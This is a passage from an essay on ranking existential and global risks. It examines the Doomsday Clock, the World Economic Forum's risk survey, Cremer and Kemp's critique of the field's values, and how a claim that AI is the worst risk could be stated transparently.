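The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, has set its Doomsday Clock since 1947. Midnight stands for a global catastrophe caused by humans. In January 2026 the magazine's experts moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight. JLW Newsletter's *Existential Risk* notes that this is the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin had already discussed AI in earlier annual statements, though the newsletter presents it as a new addition to nuclear war and climate change.

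The Doomsday Clock combines several dangers in one number, which experts choose by discussion, without a formula. They moved it from 89 seconds to midnight in 2025 to 85 in 2026 because they thought the world had become more dangerous, but the change doesn't show by how much. If halving the seconds meant doubling the risk, the danger in 2026 would be 12 times that of 1991, when the clock stood at 17 minutes, but nobody at the Bulletin claims this.

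The Doomsday Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, perhaps the closest the world has come to nuclear war. The crisis ended before the board could meet. The clock reflects the experts' view of longer trends in policy and technology, so it is a poor guide to the danger in a given week.

To compare risks using the clock, readers would need to know how the experts trade one danger against another. If a new arms treaty halved the risk of nuclear war in a year of record emissions, whether the hands should move forward or back would depend on how many climate deaths are as bad as a given chance of nuclear war, and on K. The board members may each have an answer, but readers cannot infer it from the clock's setting. The clock is reasonable as a warning from well-informed people, but it cannot support any claim about whether nuclear war, climate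 change or AI is worst.

### The World Economic Forum's risk ranking

The World Economic Forum surveys experts from business, government, academia and civil society for its yearly *Global Risks Report*. According to the World Academy of Art and Science, the top five risks in the 2026 edition are economic confrontation between states, misinformation, social polarization, extreme weather and armed conflict between states.

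This ranking covers the next two years. The same respondents also ranked the risks over ten years, and environmental dangers took the top three places, led by extreme weather. Harmful effects of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten. A headline about the Forum's "top risk" can therefore be about trade wars or extreme weather, depending on which list the writer used.

The respondents rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7. An event counts as a global risk if it would harm a significant share of the world's population, economic output or natural resources, so a trade war can outrank a famine without anyone openly comparing lives with money. Each respondent makes that comparison privately, and the average does not show it. The scale also cannot reflect how much worse extinction is than other harms, because someone who gives a severe recession a 5 can give the end of humanity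 only a 7.

The survey also divides concern about nuclear war between two entries, one for wars between states and one for biological, chemical and nuclear hazards. A single entry for nuclear war might have ranked higher.

The ranking identifies the worst risks only if the business leaders and officials surveyed judge severity well, share roughly similar values and treat the steps of the scale the same way. None of these conditions is likely to hold closely. The survey is better evidence of what influential people worry about, which is useful because their worries affect budgets. A government might reasonably ask why pandemics are missing from the top five a few years after Covid.

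### The charge that one group's values shape the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at research centers on existential risk, made a broader version of this complaint in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field's most influential framework, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", builds in the values of a small group. They said three beliefs lie behind it: that humanity should use technology to transcend its present limits, that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, and that effects on the far future matter most.

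If an existential catastrophe is anything that prevents humanity from reaching its full potential, the definition depends on beliefs about what that potential is. A peaceful farming society that lasted a million years would be a catastrophe to someone who expects humanity to settle other galaxies, but others might consider it a success. Cremer and Kemp therefore wanted researchers to study the possible causes of extinction separately from the question of what makes a future good.

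They also argued that the framework distorts which risks researchers study. Researchers looking for a single event that could kill everyone will find AI and engineered pathogens, and will pay less attention to how climate change, weak institutions and war could reinforce one another. They warned that astronomical stakes can seem to justify extreme measures, such as constant surveillance of the whole population. As a remedy, they proposed citizens' assemblies, more diverse researchers and less dependence on a few wealthy donors.

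The research by Schubert and colleagues supports part of the charge. People whose main cause was existential risk were far more likely than the British public to find extinction uniquely bad, so people in the field clearly do not represent the public on the question that determines K.

One reply is that the case for reducing these risks does not need the disputed values. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that a disaster likely to kill you and everyone you know within a few decades is worth preventing whatever you think of the far future. Shulman and Thornley reached a similar conclusion with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This reply works well for anyone who accepts the experts' odds. It works less well with the superforecasters' odds, because someone who uses those and still calls AI the worst risk is relying on the kind of value judgment that Cremer and Kemp wanted people to state.

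Defenders of the field can also say that the label combines views that many researchers hold separately or reject. A person can fear extinction without wanting humanity to colonize space, and can give extinction a large weight by holding a critical-level or average view instead of total utilitarianism. These differences weaken the description of the field as a single school, but they do not show that its members' values are typical.

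The proposed citizens' assemblies could not include the people with the most at stake in extinction, because they have not been born. An assembly might give them too little weight, just as a group of utilitarians might give them too much. A vote also cannot determine how likely a risk is, especially when the public's estimates depend so heavily on how a survey asks for them.

Cremer and Kemp's criticism therefore applies most strongly to the ethical weights. Specialists know more about pathogens and reactors than most people, but they have no similar authority over how bad human extinction would be, or whether a death in a poor country should count for more. The same criticism applies outside Cremer and Kemp's field. The Lancet Commission's decision to count lost health and to stop counting in 2100 is also a value judgment, and the health researchers who made it are no more representative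 of humanity.

### What a claimant could publish instead

Answers to all six questions fit into a few sentences. Someone who used the running example to argue that AI is the worst of the four risks could write:

> We rank AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pathogens by how bad they are, not by where money would do the most good. We use superforecasters' 2022 odds of catastrophe and extinction by 2100, assume 2 billion deaths in any catastrophe with survivors, and take a figure of 83 million climate deaths from a high-emissions projection. We count every death equally and add the equivalent of 8 billion deaths for extinction itself, which puts AI first. Nuclear weapons would rank first if that extra weight were below 6.2 billion, and climate change would rank first if deaths in low-income countries counted four times as much as deaths in high-income ones. Specialists' odds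 would put AI first in all these cases.
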